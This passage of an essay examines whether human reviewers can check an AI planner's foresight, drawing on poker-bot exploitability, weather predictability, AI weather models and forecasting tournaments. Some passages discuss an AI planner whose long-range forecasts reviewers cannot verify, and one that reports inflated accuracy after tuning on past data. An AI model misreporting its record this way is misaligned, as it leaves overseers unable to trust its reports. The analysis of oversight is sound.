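Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than its predecessor did, but a perfect opponent could have won far more from it. Cepheus does not search for weaknesses, so it did not exploit the new ones.

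The no-limit programs were worse. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested leading entries from the Annual Computer Poker Competition with a method called local best response. The tester has access to the program's strategy and starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it updates those probabilities based on how often the program would act that way with each hand. It then picks the bet with the best expected result, assuming for simplicity that nobody will bet again. The tester plays legal poker, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much against the program.

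Every program tested lost more than 3,180 mbb per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 750, the average of the big and small blinds. Yet Slumbot, second in the 2016 competition, had lost to the winner by only 12 mbb per hand. It had also beaten the third-placed program, Act1, although Act1 proved less exploitable. Lisý and Bowling traced most of the weakness to the way the programs grouped similar hands together.

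Tuning a program to do better against opponents that do not adapt can even make it less robust. Brown and Sandholm found that deleting a program's rarely chosen actions helps it against such opponents but makes it more predictable and so more exploitable. The methods behind Libratus did make play more robust in smaller games, where Brown and Sandholm could compute exploitability exactly. In one of these games, computing a new response to an unfamiliar bet, instead of rounding the bet to a familiar one, cut exploitability from 1,465 mbb to 119. Their evidence of robustness in the full no-limit game was Libratus's match.

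Some recent work on game-playing algorithms avoids the problem by testing against a worst-case opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact exploitability because tests against fixed opponents can reward agents that profit from one opponent's quirks but remain open to attack by others. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) likewise evaluates a way of grouping hands by playing an exact best response against the resulting strategy in the ungrouped game.

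### Watching moves and reading explanations

Brown and Sandholm explain that the value of a poker move depends on how often the player makes it, so a reviewer learns little from seeing it once. In the earlier example, a bluff is sound if the player bluffs one time in three and a mistake if she bluffs far more often, but it looks the same in both cases. To tell a rate of 33% from one of 40%, a reviewer would need to see about 200 such bets in the same situation, including the cards behind them, which stay hidden whenever the opponent folds. Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it might hold before it acts, so the reason for a move depends largely on hands it does not have.

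Expert opinion about good play was also sometimes wrong. Players have a rule against "donk betting", which means opening a new round with a bet after ending the previous round by calling. Pluribus did this far more often than professionals do. Cepheus, as dealer, almost never made the last permitted raise in the first round, even with a pair of aces, although some strong players do so with many hands. A reviewer who relied on customary play would have marked these choices as errors. Experts were right on other points. For example, both programs confirmed the usual advice against entering a pot by just calling, except in one seat at Pluribus's six-player table.

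Experts could still find faults, particularly in weaker programs. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the professional Darren Elias played against versions of Pluribus during its development and told the scientists about its mistakes. Within weeks it was playing at a world-class level. Against Libratus, the professionals mainly looked for weaknesses, as Communications of the ACM reports. Each night Libratus worked on up to three of the bet sizes that they had used most and that its prepared strategy handled worst. The professionals did find gaps, but they lost chips in doing so, and the program closed the gaps faster than they could profit from them.

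Unlike older poker programs, language models can explain each move in words. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations with the models' play. One small model gave correct reasons for folding a weak hand, then raised. GPT-4o described a king and a ten as weak, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Dai and colleagues then trained a model on explanations in the style of professionals. Its reasoning sounded more expert, but it still did not play well. Its successor, which could consult an equilibrium-solving program, played much better and gave explanations closer to sound theory. Reviewers who judged the first of these two trained models by the quality of its prose would have overrated it.

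Newer models play better, particularly with written guidance. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) has each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit against a strong program that approximates equilibrium play, and scores the results with AIVAT. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same opponent but gave the models rules written by experienced players, covering about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand. Ordinary software selected the relevant rules for each decision, and the model chose among the actions they allowed. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 132 to 57 mbb per hand, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 204 to 80. The rules alone, without a model, lost 132, while Slumbot had lost 194 in a separate test.

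A reviewer can read those rules, which makes this the best evidence from poker that strong play can be legible. However, the results are against one opponent, and Li and colleagues did not measure exploitability. The version without a model always takes the first action its rules allow, so an opponent who had read the rules could predict much of its play.

Publishing an equilibrium strategy does not weaken it, because its guarantee already assumes that the opponent knows it. Bowling and colleagues put Cepheus online for anyone to inspect. A reviewer can therefore have access to the whole strategy, but it fills about 11 terabytes, too much for a person to read. The reviewer can instead have a computer search for the best reply to it. In principle that takes about one pass through the game, whereas finding the strategy took 1,579. Barak and Edelman's point that checking is easier than finding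 therefore holds here, even though nobody can follow the plan by eye.

### When nobody can list the moves

The computation needs the complete rules, every option open to the opponent, and the program's response in each situation, and the game must have two players with opposed interests. Full no-limit hold'em meets all of these conditions but is too large for an exact check. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), limit hold'em was still the largest solved game with hidden information that people play.

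Adding players weakens the guarantee. Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which several players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a spot from a different equilibrium, the result is probably not evenly spaced. So an equilibrium strategy protects a player only if the others choose strategies from the same equilibrium. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that exploitability is traditionally defined only for two-player games with opposed interests, and that no method that scales to large multiplayer games is guaranteed to reach equilibrium. Given the weaker guarantee, Brown and Sandholm set Pluribus the goal of consistently beating elite professionals, so a reviewer again has to judge it by the chips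 it wins.

Lisý and Bowling's tests also show that an incomplete list of bets can hide a program's weaknesses. One of their programs distinguished every hand but had prepared for only two sizes of bet, the size of the pot and all its chips. A perfect opponent limited to those bets could have won 90 mbb per hand from it. When their tester could choose among 56 sizes, it won 2,403. A reviewer who had checked the program using only its own bets would have missed nearly all of the weakness. Failing to find a weakness with their method is also poor evidence that there is none, because the tester lost 536 mbb per hand when limited to the program's own bets, although a perfect opponent with those bets would have won.

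Outside games, any list of an opponent's possible moves is incomplete. A company's rivals can cut prices, hire away its engineers or lobby for a new law, and a planner that has thought of more of these moves than its reviewer has will know of weaknesses that the reviewer's check misses. Engineers can sometimes certify a controller for a physical system because they have equations for the system, but nobody has equations for a rival firm, so the reviewer has to rely on attacks by experts and on track records. Track records in investing, for example, are short and can mislead. Attacks may also take time to succeed. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players, and that people learned to beat the programs after playing them more.

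## Weather: a limit that better models have moved

Like pinball, the weather is chaotic but not reflexive. Forecasting centres compare each day's forecast with what happened, so a reviewer can easily get the long record that a poker reviewer struggles to build. The best-known figure for a shared limit on prediction also comes from weather, where the limit for detailed forecasts is about two weeks. In 2026, work with AI weather models put that figure in doubt for large weather patterns, but not for small ones.

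### Two kinds of chaos

In ordinary chaos, the kind that the horizon formula describes, each halving of the starting error adds the same amount of time to the forecast, so a forecaster who could keep halving it could predict as far ahead as she liked. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations with this property in 1963, and in 1969 he described a kind of chaos that limits prediction more severely.

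Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the difference with a rough calculation. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system a thousand kilometres across double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. An error in an eddy spreads to the cloud and then to the storm. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform, so it gets everything smaller than a box wrong from the start. If a model can forecast storms seven days ahead, halving the width of its boxes adds only 3.5 days, because the remaining errors start at smaller scales, where they grow twice as fast. The next halving adds 1.75 days.

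| Halvings of the box width | Horizon if every halving gains 3.5 days (ordinary chaos) | Horizon if each gain is half the last (Lorenz 1969) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 21 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 42 | 13.99 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 14 |

Palmer chose one half to keep the sum simple. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, restate Lorenz's result as a series whose terms shrink by a factor of 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, each time the scale halves, so the total is 2.7 times the first term. Whether the total is finite depends on how the energy of the air's motion is divided among scales. If the energy falls off as k^(−p), where k is the number of waves that fit into a given distance, the time an error needs to spread up from one scale to the next varies as k^((p−3)/2). For p = 5/3, the value Lorenz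 used for the atmosphere, these times shrink quickly towards small scales and the total is finite. If p is greater than 3, there is no such limit on prediction.

The same idea gives a horizon formula that can stand beside the ordinary one. According to *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), an error of size δ in turbulent flow grows at a rate of about ε/δ², where ε is the rate at which energy passes from large eddies to small ones. An error that starts at d therefore reaches the largest tolerable error D after

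T = (D² − d²)/(2ε).

Even with a perfect measurement, where d is zero, the horizon is D²/(2ε). If the reviewer's starting error is a tenth of the tolerance and the planner's is a thousand times smaller than the reviewer's, the planner can predict four times as far ahead as the reviewer under ordinary chaos, but only 1% further under this formula. If the whole atmosphere behaved this way, the second step of the argument, that the limit constrains the planner and the reviewer equally, would be almost exactly true.

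Scientists still dispute how far the atmosphere behaves this way. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly imply a finite limit. Scientists who replied to him in Physics Today denied that a butterfly in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas, arguing that molecular friction dominates at so small a scale. The most important objection for the planner and reviewer comes from Durran and Gingrich (2014), who found that large-scale errors dominated an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states) for two winter storms. They concluded that such errors, and not only a cascade from the smallest scales, may often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather systems. Better observation can reduce large-scale errors, so a planner that measured the big patterns better than anyone else would gain more than the formula above allows.

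### Where the two weeks come from

The two-week figure is slightly older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. Extrapolating from that rate gave about two weeks. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) lists other early estimates of 7 days by Thompson in 1957, 10 days by Robinson in 1967 and about 14 days by Lorenz.

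Lorenz (1975) argued in *Climatic Predictability* that errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they produce errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind in the larger patterns, even if the forecaster measured those patterns perfectly. These errors then double every three days, so a one-degree error grows to eight degrees in nine days. He inferred "an absolute limit of a few weeks" for day-to-day weather. He also thought that seasonal averages might be predictable for longer, because slow influences such as sea-surface temperature affect which conditions are likely.

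The best-known modern estimate is from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* They used the operational model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with grid boxes 9 km wide. From each of six start dates they ran ten 20-day forecasts, whose starting states differed by about as much as the uncertainty in real measurements. After 10 to 12 days, the forecasts differed from each other as much as randomly chosen weather maps do. When the starting differences were a tenth the size, this took 14 to 15 days. A pair of forecasts from an American model with 3 km boxes behaved similarly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that forecasters, who could then predict about ten days ahead, might gain up to five more.

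Their figures also show the gains shrinking. Cutting the starting error by 20% would add about one day, cutting it by half would add two, and cutting it by 90% would add up to five. Measured per halving of the error, that is about 3.1 days, then 2 days, then at most 1.5. They fitted the growth of the error E, measured as a share of its maximum, with the equation

dE/dt = (aE + b)(1 − E).

When E is large, the term aE dominates and the error grows exponentially, as in ordinary chaos. When E is tiny, b dominates, and the error grows even from almost nothing because small-scale motions such as convection keep adding to it. A starting error of one ten-billionth gave almost the same fitted curve as a tenth of today's error.

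The horizon is also shorter for smaller weather features. Zhang and colleagues put it at under 3 days for features smaller than 200 km, under 5 days below 400 km and under 10 days below 1,000 km. They saw much less room to improve forecasts of thunderstorms than forecasts of the storm systems around them.

In a 2019 Penn State announcement, Zhang said of the ultimate limit, "We believe we have found that limit". Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answered that model error has no bearing on an intrinsic limit. This is true by definition, since an intrinsic limit assumes a perfect model. But the 15-day figure came from how fast errors grow in two actual models, so it is wrong if errors grow at a different speed in the real atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues had acknowledged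 that better models might change the figure.

### Thirty days, in hindsight

An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather to turn one global map of winds, temperature, pressure and humidity into the map for some hours later. It forecasts further ahead by repeating this step on its own output. Forecasts normally start from the best available estimate of the present weather. Vonich and Hakim instead searched for the starting state that would have given the best forecast. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on the weather of 1979 to 2015, which is fast enough to make this search practical.

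For each of 732 start times, two a day throughout 2020, the researchers ran a forecast and measured its error against the weather that followed. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again, extending the forecast period in steps to 14 days. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they repeated the search over 32 days with more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts stayed measurably better than chance until day 33. They stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, a correlation of 0.6 between the forecast and observed departures from normal.

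Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search uses the weather that actually followed. The only part of the correction that might carry over to new dates is its average, and adding that to the ordinary starting states cut the error by only 1–2%. The model's grid cells are also about 100 km wide, so the result covers large weather patterns but not individual thunderstorms.

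There are two explanations for the success. The adjusted starting states may be closer to the true state of the atmosphere, in which case large patterns are predictable for about a month. Or the adjustments may cancel out GraphCast's errors. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. At four days, its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. So some of the improvement comes from more accurate starting states, but much of it comes from cancelling GraphCast's errors. Two other findings support the first explanation. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather maps, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in the standard maps.

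Their follow-up in November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, made the second explanation look stronger. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast with a set of corrections about 0.25% of the model's size. For 36 dates in 2017, this cut the ten-day forecast error by about as much as adjusting the starting state had. Adjusting both together helped little more, and how they divided the correction between the two made almost no difference. A good fit to past weather therefore cannot show whether the error lay in the starting state or in the model.

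They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and put improvements that helped GraphCast alone into GraphCast's corrections. Without this check, the adjusted starting states had cut GraphCast's error by 79% and Pangu-Weather's by 14%. With it, the figures were 31% and 21%, so Pangu-Weather gained more than before and the gap between the models narrowed. Vonich and Hakim add that agreement does not prove accuracy, because the two models may share errors. They are also less sure than before that the 30-day result reveals a longer intrinsic limit, because corrections that could change from day to day fitted the weather even better, and they could not separate tracking the atmosphere from overfitting.

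### Accurate models without the butterfly effect

A second puzzle is why AI models forecast so well. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier finding that these models lack the many-scale butterfly effect. In a physics-based model, tiny differences between two starting states grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and the tinier they are, the faster they grow. In AI models, which are still chaotic in the ordinary way, such differences grow at the same modest rate whatever their size.

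Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run the weather backwards. This should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing erase information, and trying to reverse them in a calculation makes small errors grow rapidly. Yet one of their models was skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. They concluded that such models have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

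They attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested the explanation first on a simplified system devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motion. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. When the same kind of network was trained on the full data, small errors grew rapidly and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. They argue that a model trained on coarse data learns the average influence of the small scales without inheriting their errors.

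Pangu-Weather allowed a test on real weather because its makers released separate versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, small errors grew more as they do in physics-based models, and the forecast's useful lead time fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps per forecast day, each adding some error, so repetition may account for part of the drop. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this version reproduces the true butterfly effect. In the simplified system, though, shortening the step did not produce the effect when the fast variables were missing.

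Newer models that give probabilities instead of a single forecast have some of the same gaps. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran four of them from 26 June 2021 and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as expected. But the three without any built-in physics moved energy between scales incorrectly, even though such models score well. Chen and colleagues also report that the models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence for this is thin because three of the four began with small-scale differences about as large as they could get, and all the forecasts started from one date.

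AI weather models understate how fast tiny errors grow in the real atmosphere. This does little harm while starting errors are as large as they are today, because errors of that size grow at similar rates in AI and physics-based models. It would matter for a planner that measured the atmosphere far more precisely and relied on an AI model, because the planner would overestimate how far ahead it could forecast. A reviewer who asked the planner for its estimate of the prediction horizon would get too high a number, and the planner might not know it was wrong.

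### Which part of the limit is shared

The four-step argument still holds for small weather features. No result from 2026 lets anyone predict a cloudburst over a particular valley further ahead, so neither the planner nor the reviewer can schedule a response to it a week in advance. Any plan that protects the valley has to rely on feedback, through rain gauges and sirens, or on robustness, through drains that can carry more water than usual. People can read and test such plans.

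The practical limit for forecasting large weather patterns rose from about seven days in the late 1980s to about ten by 2018, and AI models now match or beat physics-based ones at that range. Nobody yet knows whether the intrinsic limit is 15 days or 30, which weakens a simple check for reviewers. In 2019, a reviewer could have dismissed any forecast of a large storm 25 days ahead as impossible. She can still dismiss one that names the town that will flood, but a forecast that a stormy pattern will settle over the region is now harder to rule out.

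Large patterns matter most to plans that take weeks to carry out. Suppose a planner proposes to start lowering a reservoir under clear skies because it expects heavy rain in 25 days. The outlet can release 50 cubic metres a second, or about 4.3 million a day, so making room for 100 million cubic metres takes 23 days. If the reviewer's own models forecast ten days ahead, they will not cover the storm until day 15, when the reservoir will already have released about 65 million cubic metres. She would be risking that much water on a forecast she cannot check. She can reduce the risk by approving the release a few days at a time, or avoid relying on the forecast by keeping the reservoir lower throughout the flood season, which loses water and power every year.

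If emptying a coastal district takes three days, the planner's extra weeks of foresight add little, because the reviewer's models can forecast a large storm well before the evacuation must be ordered. But an evacuation cannot be adjusted much once it is under way, so the reviewer has to judge the underlying forecast before the evacuation starts.

### Checking the forecast behind the plan

Palmer describes aid agencies that settle part of the decision in advance. They work out from costs and benefits how likely an extreme event must be to justify acting, then send supplies as soon as the forecast probability passes that threshold. If sending supplies early costs $1 million and would save $10 million in a flood, the threshold is 10%. A reviewer can approve this rule without knowing any meteorology, but she still has to check that the probabilities are reliable, meaning that floods follow about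 one in ten of the forecasts that give them a 10% chance.

She can check by scoring past forecasts. She needs about 140 forecasts of 10% to tell a true rate of 10% from one of 5% or 15%, since the 95% margin of error is then five percentage points. A forecaster collects that many quickly for ordinary rain. For a flood that comes once in 50 years, 140 such forecasts would include about 14 floods, which would take a single river about 700 years. Pooling 100 similar rivers cuts the wait to about seven years, provided that the forecasts are equally good on all of them and the rivers do not all flood in the same storm.

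AI weather models have the weakest record on events that have never happened before, which are the ones evacuation plans exist for. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the models' known failures and cite work in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking events better. As a partial exception, AI models can sometimes learn from similar events elsewhere, as in research on Dubai's record rainfall in 2024. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a model will be right in the one case where its forecast might lead officials to evacuate a city. Overconfidence is also dangerous, because a model that puts a real 15% chance of flooding at 5% keeps the forecast below the agency's threshold. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which three ways of generating an ensemble from Pangu-Weather all underestimated the uncertainty.

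The reviewer also has to know when the forecasts in the record were made. The 732 forecasts for 2020 would look like the best weather forecasts ever made to anyone who did not know that their starting states were fitted to the outcome. A planner could produce such a record without meaning to deceive, for example by tuning itself on past years and then reporting its accuracy on those same years. Filing forecasts before the event, with the time of filing, rules this out. A record also applies only to the version of the model that produced it. The 24-hour-step and one-hour-step versions of Pangu-Weather share a design, but the first is useful for nine days and the second for two.

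Comparing independent models can expose a weak forecast before the weather arrives. A comparison with Pangu-Weather showed that GraphCast's adjusted starting states were partly an artefact of GraphCast. Even a perfect fit to past weather could not have shown this. The check is weaker when the models are less independent. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were both trained on the same reconstruction of past weather, so an error in that reconstruction can appear in both, and neither reproduces the many-scale butterfly effect. Agreement between an AI model and a physics-based one is better evidence, particularly for an extreme event.

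The comparison also fails when the planner can forecast further ahead than every model the reviewer has. In the reservoir example, the other models would show nothing unusual 25 days ahead, whether the planner was right or wrong. The reviewer would learn only that the planner's forecast differs from theirs, which she already knew.

Reviewers can avoid this problem by using the planner's own model, if it is public. Once trained, AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, so a county emergency office can rerun the forecast behind a plan. It can check that the planner reported the forecast correctly and see whether the plan still works if the storm is somewhat stronger or lands further up the coast. But the rerun repeats every mistake in the model, and the forecast also depends on the starting states. In the 2020 experiment, all the improvement came from the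 starting states, while GraphCast itself stayed the same. A planner with better starting states could therefore forecast much further ahead than reviewers using the same model.

If the planner also shares its starting state, the reviewer can reproduce the forecast exactly. She still cannot tell whether that state describes the atmosphere more accurately or contains adjustments that happen to suit the model, though running it in a second model would help. The remaining evidence is a series of forecasts, filed in advance, that beat the public ones at 15, 20 and 25 days. Since successive forecasts at that range overlap, a year contains only about 15 separate 25-day periods, so a planner with a new method might need several years to earn a reviewer's trust in its longest forecasts.

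## World events and business ventures: who sees further

Nobody has equations for elections, wars or product launches, and people can react to forecasts about them. But since 2024, tournaments have scored AI systems' and skilled people's forecasts of such events, sometimes on the same questions. The results are the most direct evidence on whether an AI planner sees further than its human reviewers.

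### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of forecast accuracy for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races. Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, people who finished at the top of tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. Polymarket is a website where people bet on events. The day before the November elections in the United States, the superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa's Senate seat, and Polymarket's prices put him at 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23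 and Polymarket scored (1 − 0.43)² = 0.32, where lower is better. The averages over all 16 races were 0.086 and 0.101, assuming the Democrat would also win a close race in Alaska. The superforecasters also gave the winning Democrats in Ohio and Michigan higher chances than Polymarket did, so one good judgement about the national mood may account for much of their lead.

Suppose that q is the best probability anyone could give an event at the time, and that a forecaster says p. The forecaster's expected score is

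(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid the second term, which is the same for everyone. The planner's and reviewer's scores can differ only in the first term, which is usually small. If the true probability is 70% and the planner says 70% while the reviewer says 60%, their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22, where lower is better. The planner does better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't, so luck hides its advantage over many questions. It would take about 320 independent questions like this for the planner's average lead to equal the 95% margin of error.

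### ForecastBench and its human baseline

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which software generates by filling templates with data from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from websites such as Polymarket where people have already bet on or forecast the same events. The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events, whereas looking up a lot of data helps with dataset questions.

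The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. Cassi AI's leading system had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them in preliminary results. The institute thought the overall results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

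Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, notes that the human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered its questions once, on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, compared with the 320 in the calculation above. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust every score for question difficulty. It acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

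Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from July, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, although their method normally includes discussion and updating. It also disputes that market questions mostly concern novel events. The institute's own examples include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about the frozen baseline is sound, and the institute makes it too.

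The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post by Scott Alexander from 19 November (Alexander, 2026), still cited the July results. A new round may not clearly separate human performance from AI performance, because top human forecasters now use AI to gather information and supplement their own analysis.

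### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline problem by giving current professionals and current AI forecasting programs, or bots, the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. It picked the ten bots for the team by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared 99 could not get a bot onto the team.

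Metaculus scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 against the professionals means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome a 57% chance when the professionals gave it 70%. A score of −1.25 means the bots gave it about 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
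|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The 95% interval for the spring 2026 gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out a gap close to the one a year earlier. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (two-sided p = 0.935).

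Individual bots trail the professionals by more than the bot team does. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Adding weak bots also lowers a team's score. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so a reviewer who wants a second opinion would do better to consult a few strong systems than as many as possible.

Typical reviewers, such as a company board or a planning committee, would probably do worse on the same questions than ten of the best forecasters on Metaculus. A planner that matched those forecasters would therefore still predict better than most of the people who would review its plans.

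### Can AI systems improve on market prices?

On ForecastBench's market questions, each forecaster sees the price from the market the question came from, so a system can score well by copying that price. According to Good Judgment, an earlier post by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proposes instead measuring a system's edge over the human crowd, which would let tests openly give it the crowd's forecast.

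Dominus did this for ForecastBench, using about 423,000 forecasts. The benchmark's designers had run baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. On an index where always forecasting 50% earns 50 points, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have earned about 70.9, so the models typically lowered their scores by departing from it.

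Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for multiple tests. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price the forecasters had been shown, but the test used a harder standard, the market's price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompts. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying it.

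Cassi and the superforecasters did best, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Each result is significant if tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human baseline from the start. The institute singled out Cassi because it had the top score among many entries, on some of the same data, so luck may have contributed to that score.

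The Financial Times ran a related test, summarised by Good Judgment, that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, for instance by holding at 100% before the September 2025 cut, when the market was in the low 90s. However, moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 if the cut comes and worsens it by 0.15 if it does not, so it improves the average score only if such cuts come more than 96% of the time.

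When a busy market covers an event, a reviewer can look up the price and get most of the foresight that an AI system or a superforecaster could offer. She may even improve on the price. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices in the last hour before an event are accurate on average, but that prices more than a month ahead stay too close to 50%. It estimates that a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 75% that far ahead, and about 83% for a political contract a week ahead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, which found that crowd forecasts were accurate on average but biased in some very important areas.

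Most plans have no such market. Nobody bets on whether a particular firm's new factory will make money, so there is no price for the reviewer to consult or the planner to copy.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, draft of February 2026) tested forecasts for 30 American technology ventures on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money for proposed products. All 30 launched after the language models' training data ended, and fundraising was still under way, so neither the models nor the human forecasters had access to the results.

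Each model compared 30 projects in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and picked the project it expected to raise more money. The researchers turned each model's 870 choices (30 × 29) into a ranking. They gave the same kind of comparison to 346 managers recruited online, and had three investors with MBAs rank all the projects under supervision and without technology.

They then compared each ranking with the money actually raised. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models scored above 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster.

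With only thirty ventures, the best model's correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.87 by the usual approximation. Luck probably also raised its score, since it was the best of many models. But even the bottom of that interval is above the best human score, and several other models also beat every human.

Teams of people and models did not beat the best model, and a rough calculation suggests why. If the best person and the best model made unrelated mistakes, which is the most favourable realistic case, averaging their rankings equally would give a correlation of about 0.73, slightly below the model's own. The best possible weights would raise it to only 0.77. A reviewer who overruled the model whenever she disagreed with it would therefore have chosen worse projects on average. Giving her an AI assistant might not fix this. Csaszar and colleagues cite experiments in which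 language models changed how people thought about a strategic decision without necessarily making their predictions more accurate.

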